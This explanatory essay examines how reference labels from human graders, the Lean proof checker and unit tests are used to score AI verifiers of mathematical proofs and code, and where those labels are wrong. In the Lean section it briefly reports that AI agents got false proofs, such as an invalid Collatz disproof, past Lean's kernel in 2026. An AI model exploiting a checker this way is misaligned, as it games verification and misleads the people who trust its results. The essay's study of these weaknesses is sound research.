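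GPT-6 Astra found 77.4% of the issues, including 45 of the 47 serious ones. GPT-5.6 Sol found 54.1% and Claude Fable 5.1 found 51.9%, both at medium reasoning effort. All 11 models missed 72 of the issues. However, the benchmark does not penalise extra flags, and GPT-6 Astra raised about 15 per paper, compared with 2 to 7 for the other models, so part of its lead may come from flagging more freely.

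*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) also used papers that their authors had later corrected. Its verifiers, which ran on the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, missed about 40% of the recorded errors even with eight attempts. They also raised several flags per paper that matched no recorded error. Some of these may be real errors that nobody had recorded, so the paper treats its false-positive count as an upper limit.

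These two benchmarks estimate sensitivity but can't properly measure precision, the reverse of the problem with Castillo-Ramirez's flags. The benchmarks also list mostly errors that somebody eventually noticed, so a verifier that specialised in errors nobody had noticed would get little credit.

### Low scores against expert labels

The results in *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) seem to put verifiers well below experts. The paper's verification benchmark has 888 model-written proofs of undergraduate and doctoral-exam problems. Experts with PhD-level training judged whether each proof was valid and located the errors in the invalid ones.

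GPT-5.5 had the highest F1, 76.0, when only the verdict was scored. When the verifier's explanation also had to match the experts', DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest, 65.1. Some models accepted most proofs, valid or not. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the invalid ones.

GPT-5.5 passed 112 proofs that the experts had judged invalid, and many of these passes are probably real mistakes. The experts' "invalid" labels are more trustworthy than their "valid" ones, because an expert who rejects a proof has to say where it fails and why, and other people can check that claim, whereas an expert who passes a proof only reports finding nothing seriously wrong.

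GPT-5.5 also rejected 95 proofs that the experts had passed. Kong and colleagues attributed 94 of these rejections to excessive strictness, such as objections to conventional omissions or harmless choices of notation. This looks more like a difference in standards than an inability to follow the mathematics. But the classification assumes that the experts were right to pass the proofs, so it would not reveal errors they had missed.

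Requiring GPT-5.5's explanation to match the experts' lowers its accuracy on invalid proofs from 73.3% to 55.1%, but this drop is similarly ambiguous. In some of the cases that lose credit, GPT-5.5 may have reached the right verdict for a bad reason. In others, it may have found a real flaw that the experts did not record.

The proofs were also unusually hard to judge. Kong and colleagues had a model verify each one several times, then kept the proofs on which its verdicts varied and removed the easy ones. A second expert might also score well below 100 on them. Without a second expert's score, we can't tell from a verifier's 65.1 how far verifiers are from human performance.

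Training on the experts' labels made a large difference. A 35-billion-parameter verifier trained on about 2,000 expert annotations, plus extra examples of correct proofs, scored 82.1 on 94 held-out proofs. This score counted only the verdict, and the verifier accepted a proof only if all eight of its independent checks did. GPT-5.5 scored 70.6 on the same proofs. Adding the correct proofs to the training data raised the share of valid proofs that the verifier accepted from 56.8% to 81.4%. The verifier may have become better at mathematics or learned which omissions these experts tolerate. The same uncertainty applies to the ProcessBench results of the small model trained on PRM800K.

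### Which humans?

A verifier might be better than a typical grader but not a panel, or better than a panel but not the best available expert.

Typical graders miss errors. *When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) compared teaching assistants with o3-mini, a much older model, on 30 submissions to a proof-based course. A graduate and an undergraduate assistant gave the same mark for solution quality 86.7% of the time. When they disagreed, it was often because one of them had missed an error.

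The model agreed with the graduate assistants 67.3% of the time and with the undergraduates 62.7%, which would make it the worst grader if agreement were the only measure. In many of the disagreements, it had correctly identified a mistake but penalised it more harshly than the human did. It also marked students down for skipping steps that the course allowed them to skip. The study is small, but it shows how a model can have low agreement with people without missing more errors than they do.

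Agreement can also make a model look better than it is. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) re-examined three studies in which models and people had rated code summaries, code readability and commit messages (programmers' notes on code changes). Researchers often compare a model's agreement with the median human rating to individual raters' agreement with one another. This favours the model, because a median is less erratic than any one person's ratings. To get a matched human baseline, He, Shan and colleagues held out each rater in turn and measured that person's agreement with the median of the others.

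He and colleagues compared GPT-4's ratings with those of six people who had rated how well 400 commit messages explained the reason for a change. On the half of the messages where the raters disagreed most, GPT-4's agreement with their median was 0.63, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The raters' agreement with one another was only 0.40, which gave GPT-4 an apparent lead of 0.24 (calculated before rounding). But when raters were also compared with a median, that of the other raters, their agreement was 0.57, and GPT-4's lead fell to a statistically insignificant 0.06. When GPT-4 was compared with individual raters without using a median, it kept a small but statistically significant lead of 0.07.

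Selecting contested items can also make a verifier falsely appear to beat its human graders. Items count as contested because the raters disagreed about them, so selecting these items lowers those raters' measured agreement but not an outsider's. On the most contested code summaries, GPT-4-turbo led the human baseline by 0.43 in judging whether the content was adequate. When He and colleagues put a human rater in the model's place, that person also appeared to lead, by 0.48 for Java code and 0.39 for Python.

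Over all items, people beat the original studies' best models in all nine comparisons using the matched baseline, although some of the leads were small. Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, scored significantly below that baseline in all nine. The comparisons used subjective ratings of quality, which may have no standard beyond what people think, so they provide little evidence about whether models or people are better at finding errors in proofs. However, the same statistical illusions could easily affect a comparison of verifiers.

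A matched baseline can show that a verifier is better than a typical grader. In the earlier example, three graders are each right 80% of the time and a verifier is right 95% of the time, all with independent errors. The verifier agrees with the panel's majority verdict on 85.6% of proofs. A fourth grader as good as the other three would agree with that verdict on only 73.8%, so the comparison correctly ranks the verifier above a typical grader.

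The same comparison can't show that the verifier is also better than the panel. The panel always agrees with itself, so no verifier can score higher. Someone has to check who was right when the verifier and the panel disagree. Huang and colleagues did some of this when they identified flaws that GPT-5 had caught and the graders had missed. A fair comparison would also count the flaws the graders caught and GPT-5 missed.

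The best available expert is a harder standard, partly because it depends on how much time the expert has. Authors correcting their own papers may come close, since they know the work and can return to it over months or years. GPT-6 Astra missed 22.6% of the issues in MathErrataBench, most of which came from such corrections. But the authors had also missed those problems when they first posted the papers. So a verifier could be better than an author checking a draft before posting it and still worse than the same author a year later.

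## Can a proof checker such as Lean supply the truth?

A proof checker can supply part of the truth. If Lean accepts a proof, then barring a bug in the checker, the theorem is true as stated in Lean. We can conclude much less from a rejection, because sound mathematics often fails to compile. Lean also checks only formal text, while the verifiers being scored read ordinary prose.

### What acceptance guarantees

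Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Authors mostly write tactics, short commands such as "expand this square". Lean turns these into a long, explicit chain of logical steps, and a small program called the kernel checks the chain. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lecture 14*, argue that this design suits mathematics done with AI because only the kernel has to be trustworthy, not the author of the proof.

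One example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) reports that the release consisted of 17,374,215 lines of Lean and a four-page note that did not contain the argument.

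No panel of graders could have labelled all 17 million lines of the proof. The Hard2Verify annotators needed about 16 minutes per step, and at that rate the proof would take one person working full time about 2,300 years. A line of Lean is usually a smaller step than a sentence of prose, but even someone a hundred times faster would need 23 years. Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that nanoda, an independently written checker, checked the whole proof in about 28 minutes.

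A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. It followed four questions from the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's post on the Xena blog, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026): does the formal statement match the intended theorem, does the code compile, does the code prove that exact statement, and is the proof valid? Dozens of people compiled the code. Two separate tools confirmed that it proves the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

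The statement was already in Mathlib. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described it more than a year earlier in a journal article, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof.

Using several checkers matters because a kernel is software and can have bugs. DeMillo and Lipton (2026) report in *The Industrialization of Noise* that AI agents found ways to get false results past Lean in the summer of 2026. The kernel accepted an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about a rule for generating sequences of numbers. Nanoda accepted it too because its design had the same weakness. A second checker gives little protection against shared errors like these, which also make human labels unreliable. For the Riemann hypothesis, the community therefore also used two checkers with formal soundness proofs, which show that neither can pass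 a false theorem as long as set theory is sound.

*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the official Lean Language Reference, distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit the system. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious and recommends stricter checks for them than ordinary compilation.

### From Lean's verdicts to labels on prose

To score a verifier that reads prose, researchers need labels on prose. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues produced them by having a model write each proof twice at once, in English and in Lean. One of their simplest proofs shows that 2t ≤ 1 + t² for every real number t. The English version has four steps:

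1. The square of any real number is nonnegative, so (t − 1)² ≥ 0.
2. Expanding the square gives t² − 2t + 1.
3. Therefore t² − 2t + 1 ≥ 0.
4. Rearranging gives 2t ≤ 1 + t².

Each sentence has its own line of Lean. If a line fails, the failure points to one sentence.

The researchers started from about 17,800 theorem statements already written in Lean, mostly competition problems and inequalities. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote most of the proofs and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the rest. The models had one attempt at each proof and saw no feedback from Lean, because with feedback they would have repaired their mistakes or given up. All the errors are therefore natural, meaning that the models made them while trying to be correct.

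Lean then compiled the proof. If every line passed and a second model found that the English matched the Lean, every English step got the label "correct". If a line failed, the second model used the error message to classify the fault as mathematical or only in the code. It could try once to repair the code without changing the mathematics. If it classified the fault as mathematical, the steps before the failure got the label "correct", and the failing step and everything after it got "incorrect". The second model could also discard the proof, for instance if the English and the Lean described different mathematics.

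After further filtering, the collection contains 6,370 correct and 4,264 incorrect proofs, with 152,005 labelled steps. No human labelled any of them.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues compare this with FoVer (2025), an earlier project that trained verifiers directly on formal reasoning. FoVer's labels came from Isabelle, another proof assistant, and Z3, a program that solves logical constraints. Training on formal steps avoids having to match their labels to English sentences, but the verifier then has to apply what it learned to reasoning in ordinary language.

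### What a failed step means

A Lean proof can fail even when the mathematics is sound. In one example, the task is to prove that if d divides n, then 2^d − 1 divides 2^n − 1. The proof correctly uses the fact that x − y divides x^m − y^m, but the Lean line cites it in a form that the installed version of the library does not accept, so the step fails.

To find out how common such cases were, the researchers asked Claude Opus 5 to audit 100 proofs without showing it the labels. It gave a usable answer for 99. It disputed only one of the 52 proofs labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect.

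These proofs came from the pool before the final filtering. A second audit looked at the flagged steps by type of failure, with 30 steps of each type:

| Type of first failure | Flagged steps judged sound | Share of incorrect proofs in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Formal: rewrite in the wrong direction | 28 of 30 | 2.7% |
| Formal: theorem misapplied | 26 of 30 | 9.2% |
| Formal: other | 26 of 30 | 9.5% |
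| Formal: automation misused | 23 of 30 | 13.4% |
| Mathematical: unjustified assumption | 13 of 30 | 21.3% |
| Mathematical: invalid inequality bound | 13 of 30 | 11.3% |

The researchers removed every proof whose first failure was formal. They kept the mathematical failures, although the auditor had judged 43% of the flagged steps in each of the two audited types to be sound. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think that in most of these cases the step was correct but its Lean code had failed for a formal reason, which the second model mistook for a mathematical error. The audit covered only 30 cases of each type, so the true rate for either could be from about 27% to 61%.

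Wrong labels could have a large effect on scores. LeanPRM-Bench, the held-out test set, has 100 correct and 100 incorrect proofs, and a verifier gets credit for a proof only if it labels every step as Lean did. If 43 of the 100 incorrect proofs have the first error marked in the wrong place, a perfect verifier would score at most 78.5%. The four commercial models score between 72% and 80%, so they could already be close to the limit. This estimate is rough because it applies the rate from two types of failure to the whole test set.

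It also depends on the auditor, Claude Opus 5, a language model from the same family as the models that wrote the proofs. Claude Opus 5 might accept a bad step for the same reason that Claude Sonnet 5 wrote it. Such leniency would make Lean's "incorrect" labels look worse than they are and its "correct" labels look better. The auditor could also have been too harsh, because the prompt for the second audit said that a proof checker had flagged the step, which may have encouraged the model to find fault. No human experts checked a sample of the auditor's judgements, so its accuracy is unknown.

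A failure is more informative when someone has tried hard to avoid it. Fukui, a psychiatrist with no training in mathematics, submitted a paper claiming that no three-by-three magic square can consist of nine different square numbers. The reviewer suspected a hidden mistake but didn't look for it, and advised him to formalise the argument in Lean. He spent months on this with AI coding agents. Lean accepted the reductions one by one, but to formalise the last step he had to write out a claim that the whole result depended on and that his manuscript had assumed without proof.

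LeanPRM could not allow this kind of persistence without losing the errors it was meant to collect. But once the labels are fixed, a stronger prover could attempt each flagged step with full feedback. A successful proof would at least show that the step follows from the earlier ones, though a strict grader might still want more justification on the page. A failed attempt would not show that the step is false. That requires a proof of its negation, which is impossible for the many flagged steps that are true but poorly justified.

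### The 26 disputed proofs

If we take Lean's labels as the truth, all four commercial models mislabelled the same 26 proofs in LeanPRM-Bench. Two of these proofs came up earlier, and their Lean code helps explain why the models and Lean disagree.

In one of them, the models may be right. The theorem is that among any 1,985 different numbers whose prime factors are all below 26, some four multiply to a perfect fourth power. There are nine such primes, so each number has one of 2⁹ = 512 patterns of odd and even exponents. Whenever more than 512 numbers remain, two of them share a pattern, and their product is a perfect square. Setting such pairs aside one at a time gives at least 737 pairs. This argument is step 5 of the English proof, and it is sound.

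The Lean version of step 5 makes a different claim from the English sentence. It indexes the pairs by the square roots of their products, so it counts distinct roots, and two pairs can have the same root. The Lean line failed, and the English sentence got the label "incorrect". It is unclear whether this difference caused the failure, but the second model should have discarded the proof because the English and the Lean did not match.

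The English proof confuses pairs with roots only in step 6, and the gap there is easy to close. If two pairs have the same root s, their four numbers multiply to s² × s² = s⁴, which is already the fourth power the theorem requires. So a lenient grader might pass the proof.

In the other case, the label depends on convention. The proof that a sum of quadratics has two distinct zeros breaks off after 19 steps. Step 19 only introduces the letter S for a sum, so it cannot be false. LeanPRM marks the last step of an unfinished proof as incorrect, much as the Hard2Verify annotators do when a case is missing. The proof is unfinished under any convention, so a verifier that passes it as a whole is wrong. But the models' prompt had no instructions for labeling a missing ending, and a verifier that judged each sentence on its own would have found nothing to flag.

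The small verifier with the longer training run on Lean labels matched them on eight of the 26 proofs. This doesn't show that it is better at mathematics than the commercial models, because it was wrong on 12 of the 128 proofs that all four of them labelled correctly. In one of the 12, it accepted an algebraic identity with a wrong coefficient, which all four models caught. It may have succeeded on the disputed proofs largely because it had learned LeanPRM's conventions.

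### When the formal statement is the wrong one

Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

People would notice this mistake, because nobody can prove a false statement. Mistakes that make a theorem easier are more dangerous, since the proof compiles and appears to confirm the original claim. Some mistakes come from the way Lean handles numbers. *FormalRx* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sorts errors in formal statements into 28 categories, including one for subtraction and division on natural numbers. In Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 for natural numbers, because they have no negatives, so a formula that looks right to a mathematician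 can compute something else.

Such errors are common even in benchmarks that researchers use as references. The 2026 audit *Ground False* examined 367 formal statements in ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics, and found that 104 (28%) were mathematically false. Another 100 were not false but did not match the original problems, so 204 (56%) were unfaithful in total. In six other benchmarks, the share of unfaithful statements ranged from 4.8% to 60%, depending mainly on how carefully the benchmark was made.

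The false statements cap the achievable score, as wrong human labels do. Even a perfect prover could prove at most 263 of the 367 ProofNet statements. The other 100 unfaithful statements can inflate the score, because a system can get credit for proving a theorem other than the intended one.

Sometimes the formal theorem is only part of the claimed result. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by its models, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code and estimates that in about 38 cases, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. Still, labeling a paper's main result as formally verified because the paper came with Lean code would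 have been wrong in about one case in eight.

Open competitions have the same difficulty. The website Left to Solve invites people to use AI agents on 45,232 open problems, and media reports in December 2026 repeated its figure of 2,616 solved. In the blog post Number 10's *SP-03* (2026), DeMillo says that many entries that passed the mechanical check already count as answers to the wrong question. DeMillo gives no number, so the post shows that the problem occurs but not how often.

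### When the proof is a different one

Even with the right statement, the Lean proof may not follow the prose proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, tested this with a short, wrong proof of the true theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorises the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. When they asked a chatbot running GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and its proof compiled.

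If a benchmark used that result to label the prose proof "correct", a verifier that pointed out the wrong factorisation would lose a point for being right, just as it would if human graders had missed the error. LeanPRM reduces this risk by having the model write the English and the Lean together, but it still relies on another model to check that they match.

The same thing can happen in research mathematics. Bastounis and colleagues compared OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, with its Lean code. The paper proves that solutions can blow up in finite time. One of its lemmas bounds m derivatives of a certain function using m + 4 derivatives of another, while the closest result in the Lean code needs m + 5. The Lean lemma is therefore weaker, and its proof uses a different series. Bastounis and colleagues argue that Lean establishes the theorem but does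 not verify this part of the written argument, though they do not claim that the written lemma is wrong.

They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem (determining whether an arbitrary program will ever stop), which no algorithm can solve. This rules out a perfect general method of translation, but it gives little indication of how often a good translator makes mistakes on ordinary proofs, where most sentences have one plausible reading.

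*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) argues that having a machine check faithfulness too only moves the problem. To check mechanically that a formal statement matches an informal question, a program needs a formal version of the question, and then someone has to check that version against the original. The process therefore still depends on a judgement about whether a formal statement captures what somebody meant. That judgement can be much easier than checking the proof, because a statement may take two lines and its proof 17 million. *Ground False* combined Lean with a language model and human review to correct ProofNet, so the repaired benchmark also rests on judgement.

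### What Lean cannot reach yet

The statement can be long. One attempt to state the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, in Lean needs more than 10,000 lines of new code because Mathlib lacks some of the necessary definitions. Axiom, an AI company, announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry. Understanding the statement of that classification requires about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard knows of no human who claims to have checked them all carefully, and he considers the existence of the proof by far the best evidence that the statement is right. The proof is good evidence that the formal statement is true, but much weaker evidence that the definitions describe the intended groups.

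The range of what can be formalised is expanding quickly. Buzzard started work on a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 2024, with five years of funding. Fukui recounts that Claude then produced one in 11 days, largely on its own. The proof, which Anthropic announced in September 2026, runs to more than 13 million lines. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory when he tried to compile it, and he needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

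For now, using Lean as the reference also affects which proofs end up in a benchmark. A proof enters LeanPRM as correct only if the model can write Lean code for it that compiles at the first attempt or after one repair. Sound proofs that are awkward to formalise tend to drop out or get the label "incorrect". This may help explain the difference between the two main sources of problems. NuminaMath, from which the researchers chose hard problems, supplied 93% of the incorrect proofs, while Lean-Workbook supplied 75% of the correct ones. Guessing "incorrect" for every NuminaMath proof and "correct" for all others would give the right verdict 85% of the time. The researchers balanced the two labels within each source for training so that the verifier could not use this shortcut, but balancing does not restore the sound proofs that were too awkward to formalise.

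### Should Lean be the arbiter?

Miranda (2026), in *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof*, argues that researchers should stop grading prose proofs. If a theorem can be stated faithfully in Lean, a model can write the formal proof and Lean's kernel can check it automatically. A human or AI judge then only has to decide whether the formal statement is the intended one. Miranda criticises QEDBench, a benchmark that took more than 1,000 hours of PhD-level grading, for measuring the part of the work that Lean can do. The kernel's verdict does not depend on anyone's training, so it avoids the errors that several judges can share.

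Fukui reaches a similar view from the history of refereeing. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. After years of work, the referees were reportedly 99% certain that the proof was right but could not check all the computations. A formal proof, completed in 2014, settled the matter. Fukui concludes that people are still needed to choose the statement before it is proved and to understand afterwards why the theorem is true.

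DeMillo and Lipton reject this programme. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising and reusing its proof. DeMillo and Lipton now raise three objections to machine-checked proofs.

One objection is that somebody has to check the definitions. In Euler's formula, the number of corners of a solid, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, equals 2. Euler had convex solids in mind, and the formula fails for a solid shaped like a picture frame. Mathematicians argued for about a century before they worked out which solids it covers. The evidence from ProofNet supports this objection, and Miranda accepts it, since he wants judges to concentrate on the statement.

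They also ask who checks the checker. The bugs of summer 2026 show that the question is fair, but it does not justify treating Lean as only as reliable as a panel of readers, because anyone can rerun a formal check with different software, and two of the checkers used for the Riemann hypothesis come with proofs of their own soundness. DeMillo and Lipton predict that formal provers will always report failure on truly interesting theorems, which the proof of the Riemann hypothesis contradicts. Earlier in the same debate, they and Perlis wrote that program verification was "bound to fail", which also proved wrong. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of the field, cites a formally verified C compiler as a success that increased confidence in both the compiler and the software built with it.

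Their last objection is that an unreadable proof is of little use even if correct, because readers learn only whether it has been verified. Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), by the mathematician Benjamin Friedman, makes a milder version of this argument. Friedman believes results that Lean has checked, but regards this as deferring to an authority and doesn't think he knows a result until he has studied it himself.

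This is a serious objection to treating Lean proofs as a substitute for mathematical understanding. It matters less for scoring verifiers, because a reference label for a whole proof is also a single bit. However, Lean's bit applies to the formal proof rather than the prose. Miranda's proposal works well for someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true, and it would often make a prose verifier unnecessary. But students, referees and readers of published papers need to know whether the argument in front of them is right, and a wrong factorisation in the prose is still wrong even if Lean has proved the theorem by another route.

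## Can unit tests supply the truth for code?

Failing a unit test is strong evidence that a program is wrong, but passing is much weaker evidence that it is right. With Lean, by contrast, acceptance is stronger evidence than rejection.

A unit test is a short piece of code that runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. For a function that adds two numbers, a test might check that 2 and 3 give 5. A benchmark runs a set of such tests and labels a program correct if it passes them all. Nobody has to read the program, so one set of tests can label thousands of attempts at the same task.

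SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, takes its tasks from real software projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the scoring. A model sees the existing code and a description of a problem (an issue), and writes a change to the code (a patch) without seeing the tests. Some tests fail on the original code and should pass after a correct fix. Others already pass and should still pass after the change, which shows that the patch broke nothing they cover. A patch has to pass both kinds.

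### Scoring a verifier against tests

A code verifier reads a task description and a program and classifies the program as correct or incorrect. To score it, researchers run the program's tests and count how often the verifier's classification matches the result. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, did this with eight language models and 2,686 functions. The best model, GPT-4-turbo, which has long been superseded, classified as correct 72% of the Java functions that passed their tests, but also 50% of those that failed.

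Crupi and colleagues point out that if a wrong function passes its tests and a model rightly rejects it, the rejection counts as the model's mistake. They therefore checked their benchmark, CoderEval, before using it. In 59 of its 460 problems, the reference solution failed its own tests. In 9 others an empty function passed, and in 18 more a function that just returned a fixed value, such as zero, passed. They dropped all 86 problems. This removes only the crudest faults, because a program that almost works could still pass the remaining tests.

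Some studies use a benchmark's reference solutions as examples of correct code. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) showed models such solutions from several benchmarks and counted every rejection as an error. The benchmarks included HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. But Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, had found defects in 18 of HumanEval's original solutions (11%). One of them should recognise valid dates, but missing brackets make it reject the 31st of every month. A verifier that correctly rejected this solution would be marked wrong in any study that still used it.

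Running unit tests shows exactly which ones a program passes, but not whether the program is correct. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a model reads a program and its tests and predicts which tests will pass, so running the tests is enough to check its predictions.

### Why a pass means less than a failure

A failing test shows the fault by giving an input for which the program returns the wrong result, and anyone can rerun it. If the tests pass, that covers only the inputs someone tried.

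Liu and colleagues give an example from HumanEval. The task is to return the elements common to two lists, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's function sorts the common elements but then converts them to a set, a Python structure that does not preserve order.

| Input lists | Correct result | Function's result |
|---|---|---|
| [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2] | [2, 3] | [2, 3] |
| [4, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2, 4] | [2, 3, 4] | [2, 3, 4] |
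| [6, 8, 1] and [6, 8, 1] | [1, 6, 8] | [8, 1, 6] |

The first two pairs are among HumanEval's original tests, all of which the function passes. It gets them right by luck. Python arranges a small set of whole numbers roughly by their remainders after division by eight, so numbers below eight tend to come out sorted. The third pair, which was not in the original tests, exposes the bug.

Suppose a verifier flags the conversion to a set and explains that it loses the order. The function passed HumanEval's tests and was labelled correct, so the flag counts as a false alarm, just as it would if human graders had missed the bug.

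A failed test shows that code is wrong only if the test is valid, and some tests require behaviour that the task never mentions. One SWE-bench task is to make a diagram-drawing tool show Python's type hints. The developers' own fix included a new function called get_annotation, which the tests import by name. The task description does not mention that name, so many valid solutions fail with an import error. A verifier that correctly approves one of these solutions appears to have missed a fault.

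Tests can also fail for reasons unrelated to the program. In *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), 282 tests failed on every program because the software that ran them did not supply the inputs they needed. Running the tests on the reference solution reveals this kind of fault, since the reference fails too. This check does not reveal the problem with get_annotation, because the developers' fix, which serves as the reference, contains the function the tests require.

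### How often tests mislabel programs

Liu and colleagues made an early attempt to measure the problem. They used EvalPlus, a system that generates extra tests, to raise HumanEval's average from about 10 tests per problem to 764. GPT-4's pass rate fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, and two open models that had scored no better than ChatGPT on the original tests beat it on the expanded set.

SWE-bench had the same weakness, even after human review. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts check each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Later studies still found many wrong patches that had passed its tests.

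In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had a model write additional tests, then looked for patches that behaved differently from the developers' fix. Two of the researchers reviewed each difference. One task required a function to handle missing data in two inputs, x and y. The original test covered only the case where both had gaps, so a patch that crashed when only x had gaps still passed. They also found that the software used to read the test logs misread some test names, which let more wrong patches pass. In total, 345 wrong patches had passed on SWE-bench Verified and the 300-task SWE-bench Lite. Correcting the results changed 24.4% of the rankings on Verified and 40.9% on Lite.

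*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined patches from three tools. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix. Running all of a project's tests showed that 7.8% of the passing patches were wrong. The researchers then had a model write tests to find differences in behavior between each patch and the developers' fix, and found them in 29.6% of the patches.

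A different patch may still be correct. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of these patches and judged 22 wrong and 4 right. They could not decide on the other 51 because the issue did not specify the relevant behaviour. They estimate that about 11% of passing patches are wrong, counting none of the undecided cases as wrong.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran stronger tests on patches from the 30 leading coding agents, and more of the patches failed. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

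| Study | Passing patches examined (SWE-bench Verified) | Found or estimated to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Yu, Zhu and colleagues | 584, all on 26 tasks with weak tests | 92 (15.7%) |
| Wang and colleagues | 877 | about 11% |
| Yu, Cao and colleagues | 11,041 | 2,184 (19.8%) |

The studies cover different agents and tasks, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Some of the rejections are debatable. In one task, the developers' fix converts a database password to text, and the stronger tests rejected 25 patches for not doing so. The original tests used only passwords that were already text. Whether a password should ever be something other than text depends on how people are meant to use the software.

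Even at the lower estimate, label errors would reduce a perfect verifier's score. If 11% of passing patches are wrong, it would accept only 89% of the patches labelled correct, and if 19.8% are wrong, about 80%. Assuming that every "wrong" label is right, its F1 would be about 94 at the lower error rate and 89 at the higher one.

OpenAI's audits show that unit tests mark many correct solutions as wrong. In February 2026, the company reported on 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks, mostly tests that were too strict. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required particular implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for functionality that the description left out. For example, one task's description covers a single bug, but its tests cover three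 that the developers had fixed together.

The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because tasks that a strong model keeps failing are more likely to have faulty tests. But it amounts to about 82 tasks, so at least 16% of all 500 are flawed.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, the tests required a parameter that the task description did not mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from the project's release notes. A verifier trained on the same notes might reject a valid patch for lacking the parameter. This would raise the verifier's score, because the faulty test rejects the patch too.

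OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, identified 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and a separate review by engineers identified 249 (34.1%). Some tests were too strict, and others let incomplete fixes pass. These percentages don't measure how many labels are wrong, because even a badly designed test will usually label a hopeless patch correctly.

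The same problems affect programs that check office work done by AI agents. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) examines graders that open an agent's files and check, for instance, whether the totals match. The study comes from Scale, which sells training data for such tasks. Coding models wrote 603 graders, all of which gave full marks to the reference answer. The researchers then changed the most important number in the finished document for each of 38 tasks. None of the 38 graders failed the altered document. Twenty-five still gave it full marks. The other 13 detected the error, but averaged that result with so many other checks that the score fell by at most 10.7%.

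Shi and colleagues also found graders that were too strict. In OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer tasks, an agent that schedules a meeting at a slightly different time can score zero, the same as an agent that does nothing. Scale has a commercial interest in showing that ordinary graders are unreliable, but the 38 graders that failed to reject the altered documents came from its own production process, so that result is not simply a criticism of competitors.

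### How to make stronger tests

The obvious remedy is to try more inputs. For each HumanEval problem, EvalPlus started with about 30 inputs written by ChatGPT and altered them automatically to produce about 1,000 more, for example by adding one to a number or deleting an item from a list. To get the expected results, it ran a trusted implementation on the same inputs, a method called differential testing.

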